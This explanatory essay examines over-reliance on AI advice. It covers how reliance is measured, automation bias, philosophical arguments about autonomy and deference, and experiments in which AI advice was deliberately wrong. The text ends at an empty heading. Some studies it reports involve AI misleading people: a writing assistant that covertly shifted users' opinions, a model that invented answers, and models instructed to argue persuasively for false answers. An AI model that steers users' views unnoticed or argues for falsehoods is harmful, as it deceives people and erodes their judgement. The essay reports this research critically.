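# Over-reliance on AI advice, human autonomy, and interfaces that argue instead of recommending

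## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

AI decision support is software that advises on a decision that a person formally makes. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave crowd workers in Japan a simple version. Each participant read 50 short profiles of people in the United States around 1994, which listed gender, age, education, marital status, occupation, type of work and weekly hours. For each profile, the participant guessed whether the person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, saw an AI's answer with a short explanation, and then answered again, keeping or changing the first guess. A doctor using diagnostic software or a loan officer using a credit model is in much the same position, with more at stake.

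The AI in this experiment was right about exactly 70 percent of the profiles. Participants' own first guesses were right about 64 percent of the time, on average across this task and two others. The AI's advice was therefore useful but sometimes wrong, so participants could make two kinds of mistake. Over-reliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. This is hard to do because participants cannot tell whether the advice is right when they have to decide.

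These terms describe behaviour rather than trust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates the two because people also follow advice to save time or effort, whatever they think of the adviser. In one of its examples, lawyers filed a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. The citations came from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The lawyers relied on the model, though they may not have trusted it much.

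Automation bias, an older and wider term, is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction or warning, as when a radiologist orders a biopsy of healthy tissue because the software marked it. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system failed to flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked.

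### Control rooms and cockpits

Research on these errors began with industrial plants and aircraft, decades before chatbots. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate process plants partly because they regard operators as unreliable, yet leave operators the tasks that could not be automated, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. Automation makes people worse at both. Vigilance experiments had shown that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying attention to a display on which very little happens. Skills also fade without use, so an operator who takes over in an emergency is out of practice when unusual skill is needed.

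Bainbridge argued that if a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for a task, then asking a human to decide which of the computer's decisions to accept is "an impossible task". Bainbridge also anticipated much of the current worry about AI, writing that an operator who follows a computer's advice gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'".

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined the terms that the field still uses. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, often caused by too many false alarms. Designers and managers commit "abuse" when they automate a function without considering how this affects human performance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of misuse and one of disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal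 Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of pilots in simulated flights, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues traced both kinds of error to the use of automated cues as a shortcut, in place of a careful search for information. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) described an experiment from this line of work in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and the alert system falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the experimenters had reminded them before the flight of five other indicators of fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots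 answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

That result has no comparison group, so it cannot show how the same pilots would have acted without the alert system. Skitka filled part of that gap with an experiment on 80 undergraduates, described in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an automated monitor that prompted them. The experimenters warned these students that the monitor could err and that the gauges never did. Out of 100 events, the monitor gave no prompt for six and a false directive for another six.

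Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, while students without a monitor missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of its six false directives, although the correct reading was on their screen. On average they underrated the machine, guessing that about 82 percent of its directives were correct when the true figure was 94 percent. In a second experiment, Skitka added a crew member to help watch, but the number of errors did not fall.

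Yet the students with the monitor did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the students who worked alone. The aid prevented more mistakes than it caused. Any measure of over-reliance has to account for both effects, and some common measures do this badly.

### The measures

The crudest measure of reliance is the share of final answers that match the AI's. In the income task, participants with a single AI adviser gave the same final answer as the AI 86 percent of the time. A good part of that agreement is coincidence rather than reliance, since two reasonably competent judges of the same profile will often reach the same answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

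Researchers ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice and again afterwards, then look at the cases where the first answer differed from the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found this two-step procedure in 20 of them. The results may not carry over to software that shows the advice first, as plenty of real software does, because people may treat advice differently once they have committed to an answer.

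The two answers yield the switch fraction, which He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, write as:

switch fraction = (cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer) ÷ (cases of initial disagreement)

For the income task with one adviser, the switch fraction was 0.54, much lower than 86 percent. It still does not distinguish switches to correct advice from switches to incorrect advice. When a person and an adviser disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right, so researchers can divide the disagreements by who was right and compute a ratio for each group. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed these two ratios in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the counting rules case by case.

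Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person kept their own answer, among those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. A perfect user scores 1 on both. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never switches has the reverse.

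Tsuchiya and Baba found a RAIR of 0.59 and an RSR of 0.49 when participants predicted income with advice from one AI. When participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, again with an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, RAIR fell to 0.36 and RSR rose to 0.73. People kept their own view more often in the reoffending task, so they rejected more of the AI's wrong advice but also more of its correct advice.

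Two other ratios are based only on the person's final answer, not the first one. The over-reliance ratio is the share of cases with wrong AI advice in which the person's final answer was also wrong. The under-reliance ratio is the share of cases with correct AI advice in which the person's final answer was wrong. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten used this older approach and ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues.

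For numerical estimates, where people can move part of the way, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a house is worth 200,000 dollars, the AI's figure is 300,000, and the person settles on 250,000. The weight of advice is 0.5, because the person moved halfway to the AI's figure. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means they adopted it fully. Like the switch fraction, it measures how much the person moved but not whether moving was a good idea.

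### One hundred decisions

In an invented example, a person makes 100 yes/no decisions with advice from an AI that is right in 80 of them. The person's first answer differs from the AI's in 30 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of those. After seeing the advice, the person switches in 15 of the 18, correcting a mistake each time, and in 6 of the other 12, giving up a correct answer each time. Where the two agree from the start, the person keeps the answer.

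The AI is right in 80 cases and the person disagrees in 18 of them, so both are right in 62. The AI is wrong in 20 cases and the person disagrees in 12 of them, so both are wrong in 8.

| First answer | AI's answer | Cases | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 62 | 62 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 8 |
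| All cases | | 100 | 83 | 17 |

The switch fraction is 21/30, or 0.70. RAIR is 15/18, or 0.83, and RSR is 6/12, or 0.50. The under-reliance ratio is 3/80, or just under 0.04. The over-reliance ratio is 14/20, or 0.70, so when the AI is wrong, this person also ends up wrong 70% of the time.

That looks alarming. But the person alone would have had 62 + 12 = 74 right answers, and with the advice has 83. The gain is the 15 good switches minus the 6 bad ones. In terms of the two relative measures:

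change in right answers = RAIR × 18 − (1 − RSR) × 12 = 15 − 6 = 9

The person also beats the AI, which has 80, by correcting 6 of its mistakes and spoiling only 3 of its successes. People usually do worse than this. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments, people with AI did better on average than people alone, but often worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

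An over-reliance ratio of 0.70 can go together with better decisions because 8 of the 14 errors it counts are cases that the person had wrong before seeing any advice. The AI failed to help in those cases, but it did not mislead the person. This mismatch between the ratio and the quality of decisions is clearest when people with other habits judge the same 100 cases.

| What the person does | Right answers | Over-reliance ratio | Under-reliance ratio |
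|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all advice | 74 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Follows all advice | 80 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Switches as in the example | 83 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Chooses correctly in every disagreement | 92 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

In this example, someone who never reads the advice still gets an over-reliance ratio of 0.40, and so does someone who handles every disagreement with the AI perfectly. The ratio cannot go lower unless the person rethinks an answer that the AI has just confirmed. A drop in the ratio alone is therefore poor evidence that an interface has improved anyone's decisions. If the person in the example stopped reading the advice, their ratio would fall from 0.70 to 0.40, but they would also lose nine right answers. For this reason, some researchers use signal detection methods, which measure a person's ability to tell good advice from bad separately from their general readiness to accept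 it.

RAIR and RSR leave out the 8 shared mistakes, which is not quite right either, because agreement can itself do harm by discouraging a second look. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with the help of two AIs, provides some evidence of this. When one of the AIs confirmed a team's wrong answer, the rate at which the team failed to take up correct advice rose to 64.5 percent. Small numbers are also a problem. RSR in the example rests on 12 cases, so one different choice moves it by 0.08. In the income task, it varied widely between participants, with an average of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.32.

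"Over-reliance" refers to different fractions in different studies, which makes their results hard to compare. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports an over-reliance rate of 1.7 percent, the share of initially correct answers that the teams gave up for wrong advice. By that measure, the person in the example has a rate of 6/74, or 8 percent. One formula in Raees and Papangelis divides the same six bad switches by all 30 disagreements, which gives 20 percent. Dividing them by the 12 cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong gives 50 percent, and the over-reliance ratio is 70 percent. All four figures describe one person on the same 100 decisions, so an over-reliance percentage means little without its denominator.

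### Recommending and arguing

Every measure so far depends on the AI giving one answer, which the person accepts or rejects. These measures are poorly suited to conversations with a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that influence builds up over many turns, that a user may accept one claim in a reply and doubt the next, and that for advice on a career or a relationship there may be no correct answer to score against.

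The take-it-or-leave-it arrangement is also a design choice. A recommender interface gives the AI's answer, with or without an explanation, for the user to accept or reject. An argumentative interface presents reasons for and against, which the user can question, attack or add to. For the income task, a recommender would show "over 50,000 dollars", perhaps with a sentence explaining why. An argumentative interface might list a university degree and a managerial job as reasons for that answer, and a 25-hour week and an age of 23 as reasons against it. The user could ask why the hours matter so much, or object that the job title counts for little at that age. Some systems then recalculate the result with an argumentation framework, a graph of which arguments attack or support others. Other systems recommend nothing and let the user weigh the arguments.

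Bainbridge made part of this case in 1983. For an operator to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must reach them by methods and criteria the operator can follow, even if these are less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees can't trace the reasoning back to where the disagreement starts.

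## Why following good advice might still cost autonomy

In the example of 100 decisions, the person who follows all of the AI's advice gets 80 right, six more than they would get alone. Some philosophers think this person has still lost something. Three claims tend to get mixed up here. The first is that over-reliance causes errors, which can be checked by counting them, and this claim would be weaker if the AI were more accurate. The second is that deference makes a decision less the person's own. Deference means adopting an adviser's conclusion because the adviser holds it, without weighing the reasons oneself, and it could have this effect even when the conclusion is right. The third is that people such as doctors and judges may owe it to a patient or a defendant to use their own judgement. If they do, a doctor who defers wrongs the patient even if the treatment works.

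### Autonomy in one domain

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, define autonomy as the ability to decide and act on values that are significantly one's own. It requires competence, which covers the mental abilities needed for practical reasoning, such as memory, planning and self-control. It also requires authenticity, which means that the values behind a decision belong to the person and do not come from distortion or illegitimate outside influence. Both can vary between domains of skill, so a radiologist might lose autonomy in reading scans but keep it everywhere else. Some losses are harmless. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may still come out ahead if they write better code with the AI. They consider losing control over decisions or values much worse.

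Their argument about competence starts from how tools fail. A broken shovel looks broken. Radiologists can see when a patient in an MRI scanner stops holding their breath, and they pause the scan because they know the image will be poor. Pilots memorize what to do when an indicator lights up. But a wrong answer from an AI system usually looks like a right one. Confidence scores don't help much, because a small change to an input can produce a wildly wrong output with high confidence. At best, users know how often the system is right in general, so they have little basis for deciding when to check more closely.

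Buijsman and colleagues connect AI errors to autonomy through metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. To govern themselves, people have to be able to tell whether their decisions serve their own aims, and they do this partly through feelings of doubt and certainty. When an AI gives no sign that it has failed, people don't feel doubt when they should, and they keep making decisions that work against what they want. This is a real loss of self-government, but it happens only if the AI is sometimes wrong.

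The argument about authenticity does not depend on error in the same way. Values change over a lifetime, and Buijsman and colleagues propose that a change is authentic only if the person can become aware of it, since otherwise they cannot judge whether it fits their deeper commitments. As evidence that AI can shift views unnoticed, they cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that quietly favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their opinions when the researchers asked afterwards. Only 10 percent noticed the slant when it matched their existing view, and 30 percent when it did not. In another experiment, by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI went on making the same kind of error without it.

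These experiments show short-term effects on one opinion and one classification task. Buijsman and colleagues conjecture that such effects add up over years into different values. Their test for authenticity concerns only whether people are unable to notice a slant, not whether they simply fail to notice it.

One of several remedies they propose is to change the AI's role. When people's main job is to correct an AI that does the same task, they have the same lapses of attention and skill that Bainbridge described in process plants. The more people trust a self-driving system, the slower they react, but if they keep steering while the car nudges the wheel and changes the pressure in the pedal, their reactions don't slow. In a Swedish breast-screening study by Dembrower and colleagues, one radiologist and one AI read each image with no contact between them, so the radiologist could not defer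 to the AI. A flag from either sent the patient for further tests, and this arrangement found more cancers than the usual pair of radiologists.

Where people do see the advice, Buijsman and colleagues want designers to supply "defeaters", a term in the theory of knowledge for reasons to drop a belief. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the source, such as a warning that this patient is unlike anyone in the training data. A rebutting defeater is evidence for a different conclusion. (Their paper calls these "undermining" and "undercutting" respectively, but the labels used here are more common.) Their example is NarxCare, a system that predicts from a patient's purchases whether they may be addicted to opioids. Its data can include painkillers bought for a pet. A note that the prescription came from a vet would give the doctor a reason to set the prediction aside.

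Their last proposals concern reflective practice. They suggest that professionals regularly do the task without the AI, as pilots already train to do, and that interfaces include some "positive friction", meaning steps that slow users down enough to notice what they are doing and why. They admit that the evidence for both defeaters and friction is still thin.

### Deferring against the evidence

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish two kinds of automation bias that older research treated as one. In weak automation bias, a person follows the system without checking the available evidence. They regard this as negligence. In strong automation bias, the person looks at the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. They regard this as deference. They illustrate with a study by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts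 estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one 38 times.

Jovchevski and colleagues give three arguments for calling this a failure of autonomy rather than just bad luck with a generally good adviser. The arguments differ greatly in scope.

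The narrowest argument is about consistency. Suppose a radiologist's software classifies a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist sees that the nodule has spiky edges and that the patient smoked heavily, recognises both as warning signs, and concludes that the nodule is probably not benign. But the radiologist discharges the patient anyway, because the software has more authority. People who govern themselves do not act on beliefs that they could easily recognise as incompatible. This radiologist does, so the discharge is not autonomous. The argument works only if the radiologist is fairly sure. A radiologist who is in doubt and trusts the software more than their own eye is being consistent in discharging the patient, and a lot of real deference is probably like this.

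They explain the case of the doubtful radiologist by appealing to the capacity to revise beliefs. Trust in the software is a belief, so it should respond to evidence. One apparent mistake need not reduce it. But if the radiologist keeps abandoning correct judgements for the software's wrong ones and never trusts it any less, there is reason to think the trust is no longer under the radiologist's control. They do not say how many mistakes this takes, and it is hard to see how anyone could give a general number.

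The broadest argument concerns the workplace. On some theories, autonomous people must see themselves as having the standing to decide. Organisations can weaken that sense by requiring a written justification from staff who depart from the system's recommendation but not from those who follow it. Staff then challenge the system less often, get less practice at judging for themselves, and so trust themselves less. This is plausible, but on this account deference is more a symptom of lost autonomy than a cause. It also suggests that a better interface would help little if the justification rule stayed the same.

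The claim about professional duty has a separate basis, which Jovchevski and colleagues borrow from the debate on autonomous weapons. Many in that debate hold that a machine must not decide to kill because it cannot appreciate the worth of the person it would kill. Keeping a human in charge is supposed to solve this, but a human who approves whatever the system recommends adds nothing. Whoever decides must be able to use the facts of the case to justify the decision to the people it affects. A doctor who says only that the system has usually been right gives the patient a reason to trust the system but no information about the nodule. Legal requirements for human oversight, such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act, are based on the same idea. Jovchevski and colleagues even call a fatal error that a person makes by deferring to a machine morally worse than the same error by a fully autonomous machine.

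They propose adding deliberate friction. They trace strong automation bias to excessive trust, and note that explanations of the AI's advice sometimes increase trust even when the advice is wrong. Giving more support for the recommendation is therefore the wrong solution. They favour rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the advice is wrong, along with "reflection machines", programs that question users about the advice before they act on it. If software suggests one diagnosis, for example, the screen would also show the laboratory values that fit another. With too many such prompts, doctors would have to do all the work themselves or would learn to click past them. The prompts also don't suit decisions that someone has to make within seconds.

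### The case for deferring

However, people defer constantly, and they are usually right to. Hardly anyone checks a calculator's answer by hand or surveys a road to check a map, and patients trust clinicians whose reasoning they could not follow. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a strict version of this idea, the "pre-emption thesis", which holds that an authority's view replaces one's own weighing of the evidence rather than just adding to that evidence. The thesis comes from the philosophers Joseph Raz, who wrote mainly about political and legal authority, and Linda Zagzebski, who applied it to belief. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) extends the thesis to AI to test it.

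Its main support is the track-record argument, which is strong, as a simple example shows. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 yes/no cases, a doctor is right in 700, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 340 cases, of which the AI is right in 270 and the doctor in 70. If the doctor always defers, 900 answers are right. If the doctor instead insists on their own answer in 100 of the disagreements, picked at random, the number of right answers falls by about 59. Giving their own opinion "some weight" therefore lowers accuracy unless the doctor can pick out cases where they are more likely to be right than the AI.

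The argument for deferring to AI gets harder to resist as AI improves, and judgement is no longer an obvious exception. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, cite a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues in which moral advice from large language models was rated more moral, thoughtful and correct than a human expert's. These ratings measure how good the advice seems, which may differ from how good it is, but people choose human advisers on much the same basis. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* draws out the implication that deferring to AI can look ethically required as well as rational if AI reliably does better than human deliberation by the measures that matter morally. For example, a doctor who overrides a better adviser to remain the author of the decision puts that authorship ahead of the patient's welfare.

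A person who defers to an adviser need not give up self-government. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, quotes Raz's reply that in following an authority "one's ultimate self-reliance is preserved", because one uses one's own judgement to choose whom to follow. On this view, choosing a good adviser and then following their advice is a way of exercising autonomy.

### Which replies survive a very accurate AI

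One reply is that somebody has to notice when the AI fails. Lange rejects pre-emption for roughly this reason and proposes that people defer to the AI except in four situations: the question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved itself, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the user has a reason that the AI plausibly did not consider. Users' own reasons still count, which should also slow the loss of expertise. A manager could check much of this list before seeing any particular case. Only the fourth situation requires the user to keep thinking about the case at hand, so how much thinking the proposal preserves depends largely on how often that situation comes up.

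Overriding a very accurate AI is rarely justified. In the example above, the AI is right in 270 disagreements and the doctor in 70, so a warning sign justifies an override only if it is about four times as common when the AI is wrong as when it is right. If the AI is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, those numbers become 297 and 7, and the sign has to be about 42 times as common, a standard few hunches meet. This reply therefore weakens as the AI's accuracy improves, except where conditions change and its old record no longer applies.

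But the arithmetic treats all mistakes as equally bad, and they seldom are. If missing a tumour is 50 times as bad as ordering a needless test, the doctor should order the test even when the odds against a tumour are 42 to 1. An AI could take that into account, but someone has to choose the number 50, and the patient might choose differently. So even a medical question can involve a value judgement, and a record of correct diagnoses is no evidence that the AI will make that judgement well. Other choices are almost entirely about values. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* argues that the values at stake in such choices often cannot be measured on a single scale. If so, there may be no best answer for the AI to find.

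Advice can weaken a person's autonomy even when it matches their own answer. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured but gave reasons they cared less about. Another reasoned from the person's values to the opposite option. The third matched the person's values in both its reasons and its recommendation. When asked which adviser they would consult, participants most often chose the one that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite option (40 percent of choices). That preference weakened when they considered the advisers for new tasks. Participants rejected all three advisers in 12 percent of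 choices about which to consult and 38 percent of choices about which to let act on their behalf. The choices were hypothetical, and a questionnaire measures values only roughly, but many participants seem to have wanted material for their own thinking more than confirmation.

The reply from values still holds for a highly accurate AI wherever people dispute what counts as accurate, though an AI that knew its user's values very well would weaken it. Raz's theory also limits authority in a way that no improvement in the AI would change. As Kirby explains, Raz holds that authority is justified only where getting the matter right is more important than deciding it for oneself. Choosing a career or a partner is partly a way of making one's own life, however good the advice. Gur, in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, concludes that Raz balances authority against autonomy but does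 not remove the conflict between them.

The argument about responsibility also holds when the advice is good, at least for those who accept it. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for their dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision, even if the AI always reaches the same conclusion as human experts. The argument covers people with existing obligations, such as judges and doctors, but not someone following a map. It is weakest where the AI is clearly better than the professional. A patient may well prefer a more accurate diagnosis to a more respectful procedure, and Jovchevski and colleagues themselves concede that human intervention can be undesirable when a system far outperforms people at a task they cannot check. Perhaps the doctor can still own the decision to rely on the system and explain that to the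 patient. The two sides mainly disagree about whether that is enough.

The remaining reply is that most of the case for deferring is right, but people may not defer in the way it describes. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, treat autonomy in forming beliefs as a matter of degree and include trusting others with good reason among its features. Kirby makes a related point that Raz can say following an authority preserves self-reliance only if the follower has a reliable belief that the authority deserves to be followed. Someone who has looked at an AI's record and decided to follow it on certain questions meets that condition, but someone who accepts whatever appears on the screen does not, even if the AI has an excellent record.

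Landes and colleagues found people doing something closer to the latter. In one experiment, participants asked a chatbot questions and got either sensible answers or rambling, inappropriate ones, then received its advice on an everyday moral dilemma. They trusted the rambling chatbot less, but the researchers detected no difference in how far its advice moved them. In a further experiment, 663 people in the UK considered dilemmas such as whether to sell an old laptop to an uncle for the agreed 200 dollars or to a stranger for 300. The chatbot always recommended the selfish option, and gave good reasons, absurd reasons (laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated), or no reasons, only a restatement of the problem. Good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons did, and absurd reasons pushed them away from the selfish option.

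So the participants mostly checked the advice for obvious nonsense and then followed it. The stakes were low, and one dilemma about a laptop is weak evidence of how a doctor treats a patient. Still, the pattern is a problem for the defence of deference, which justifies following an adviser because of its record. These people had evidence about the adviser's quality and made no visible use of it. If an AI were nearly always right, this habit would do little harm, but people would still be following the advice without considering how reliable the AI was.

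### What an interface would have to do

The replies that survive justify requirements beyond showing one answer from the most accurate system available, with a warning when a case is unlike its previous ones. That would be enough if errors were the only concern. A professional who must justify a decision by the facts of the case needs to see those facts, including the ones that count against the recommendation, and needs a way to add facts that the AI lacked. Where the answer depends on how bad one mistake is compared with another, the interface has to show that weighting and let the user change it. To defer knowingly, users need to see the AI's record on cases of this type, choose where to follow it without review, and be able to reverse that choice. The interface should add extra steps only where the user's own reasons could change the outcome, because elsewhere they waste time and teach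 people to click through.

An argumentative interface could meet several of these demands because it shows reasons on both sides and accepts objections, but showing people reasons does not make them weigh those reasons. In the laptop experiment, participants who saw good reasons reported more rethinking than those who saw none, but their answers shifted no more. Designers therefore cannot rely on users' reports alone to tell whether an interface made them think.

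Researchers also cannot infer autonomy from the accuracy of the decisions. Imagine two loan officers who see the same AI advice on the same 100 applications and make identical decisions, both before and after seeing it. Their accuracy, RAIR and RSR are the same. But one can explain each decision and would change it on learning that an applicant's income is seasonal, while the other follows the score. To detect this difference, researchers have to change something else. They can keep the recommendation fixed and swap the reasons, as Landes and colleagues did, take the AI away and see what the person can still do, or add a relevant fact and see whether the decision responds to it.

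To detect shifts in a person's values, researchers need to measure those values before the person first uses the AI. If they score decisions only against the values the person holds afterwards, an AI that gradually shifts those values towards its own advice will appear to be getting more accurate.

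## Experiments in which the AI's advice is wrong

A good AI system makes too few mistakes for researchers to see how people handle them, so experimenters usually arrange for the advice to be wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) did this by asking about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Online text rarely mentions such details, and the language model in the study, Step 3.5 Flash, invented an answer almost every time. Across five experiments, 3,132 people each answered six of these questions and could always reply "I don't know".

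In the first experiment, half of the participants could consult the AI on each question. Those without it declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, and those with it declined 6 percent. The live AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers from the same model. This time the figures were 44 percent without the AI and 3 percent with it.

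The other three experiments, with 2,508 people, added money. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. In the last of these experiments, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, much as AI summaries do in search engines. It gave these results, in percent of questions:

| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
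|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 35 | 27 | 38 |
| AI, no payment | 1 | 7 | 92 |
| No AI, payment | 39 | 27 | 34 |
| AI, payment | 7 | 14 | 79 |

The share of right answers fell from 27 to 7 percent, so the AI's wrong answers replaced not only "I don't know" but also most of the answers that people would have got right alone. Across all three experiments, accuracy without payment fell from 27.5 to 9.2 percent. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence nevertheless rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale without payment, and from 37.7 to 73.5 with it.

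Payment doubled the share of right answers among people who saw the AI's answers, and paid participants consulted the AI less often when doing so was optional. But at the rates in the table, a paid participant with the AI still lost about 6.5 cents per question, while one without it lost less than a cent and one who declined every question would have lost nothing. The researchers had predicted that payment would increase declining by less when the AI was present, but they found no such difference.

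### What an AI made to fail can show

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. That is true in hindsight, but the participants did not know how bad the AI was, and nobody told them the right answers. People are often correct to assume that a chatbot knows more about films than they do. The researchers tried the questions on three newer models, which all got the one about Monica's vehicle wrong but often answered the others correctly.

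The design shows that making an answer available causes people to stop saying "I don't know", and that they mostly fail to notice the answer is false. It cannot show how often people do worse with an ordinary AI, because the researchers picked questions on which the AI would fail. No group got correct advice, so it is also unclear whether people stop declining to answer just as readily when the AI is right, which would do no harm.

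Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) tested both correct and wrong advice on 1,372 people, using puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions, assigned at random, made it give either the right answer or a wrong one. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people working alone got about 46 percent of the puzzles right. With the chatbot, they got 71 percent right when it was correct and about 31 percent when it was wrong. Once they had opened the chat, they followed correct advice more than 90 percent of the time and wrong advice about 80 percent of the time.

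Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's output with little scrutiny. But their figures also imply that it can pay. If the chatbot is right in a share *p* of cases, and people use it in the same way whatever *p* is, then:

average accuracy = 71*p* + 31(1 − *p*)

This exceeds 46 percent whenever *p* is above 0.375. An AI that was right 80 percent of the time would raise the average score to 63 percent. People who barely distinguish good advice from bad can therefore still gain overall, as expected from the track-record argument for deference. Their reliance harms them badly only when the AI is wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* found that neither time pressure nor payment with feedback eliminated this harm.

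### Advisers with a bad record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report four experiments testing whether people learn to discount a bad adviser over time. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four discussions, it argued only for right answers with one group, only for wrong answers with a second, and for an even mix with a third. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

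In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each discussion. In the fifth discussion, an adviser with a perfect record persuaded 95 percent of students, and an adviser that had been wrong four times persuaded 61 percent. In the second experiment, 128 students got no such feedback, and the two advisers persuaded 90 and 89 percent, respectively.

These rates are high partly because the student had felt very unsure about the fifth question. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the researchers chose the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. When students got feedback on the earlier questions, an adviser with a perfect record talked 67 percent of them out of the right answer, compared with 21 percent for an adviser with a bad record. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48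 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Students' reliance started high and fell only when they learned of the AI's errors. Outside the laboratory, people often get such feedback late or never. They mostly ask an AI about things they do not know, and when a job application or a business decision fails, it may be unclear whether the advice was to blame.

Some students in the third experiment had no discussion and saw only a message claiming that a particular answer was correct. On the final question, where the advice was always wrong, 17 percent of them accepted it, compared with 42 percent of those who had a discussion. But discussion also gave students some basis for judging the advice. On the four earlier questions, it persuaded students who got no feedback to accept 81 percent of the right answers they had initially rejected and 48 percent of the wrong ones. With the message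 alone, the figures were 25 percent and 32 percent. Each adviser was always right or always wrong on those four questions, so accumulated trust might explain part of the gap.

A pooled analysis of the four experiments avoids that problem by using only the first and last discussions. Language models arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 1 percentage point with people who had been 50 percent confident in their own answer, and about 17 points with people who had been 90 percent confident. An interface that argues can therefore mislead more people than one that just states an answer. Arguing seems to protect mainly people who already know something about the subject.

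### People who can check the advice

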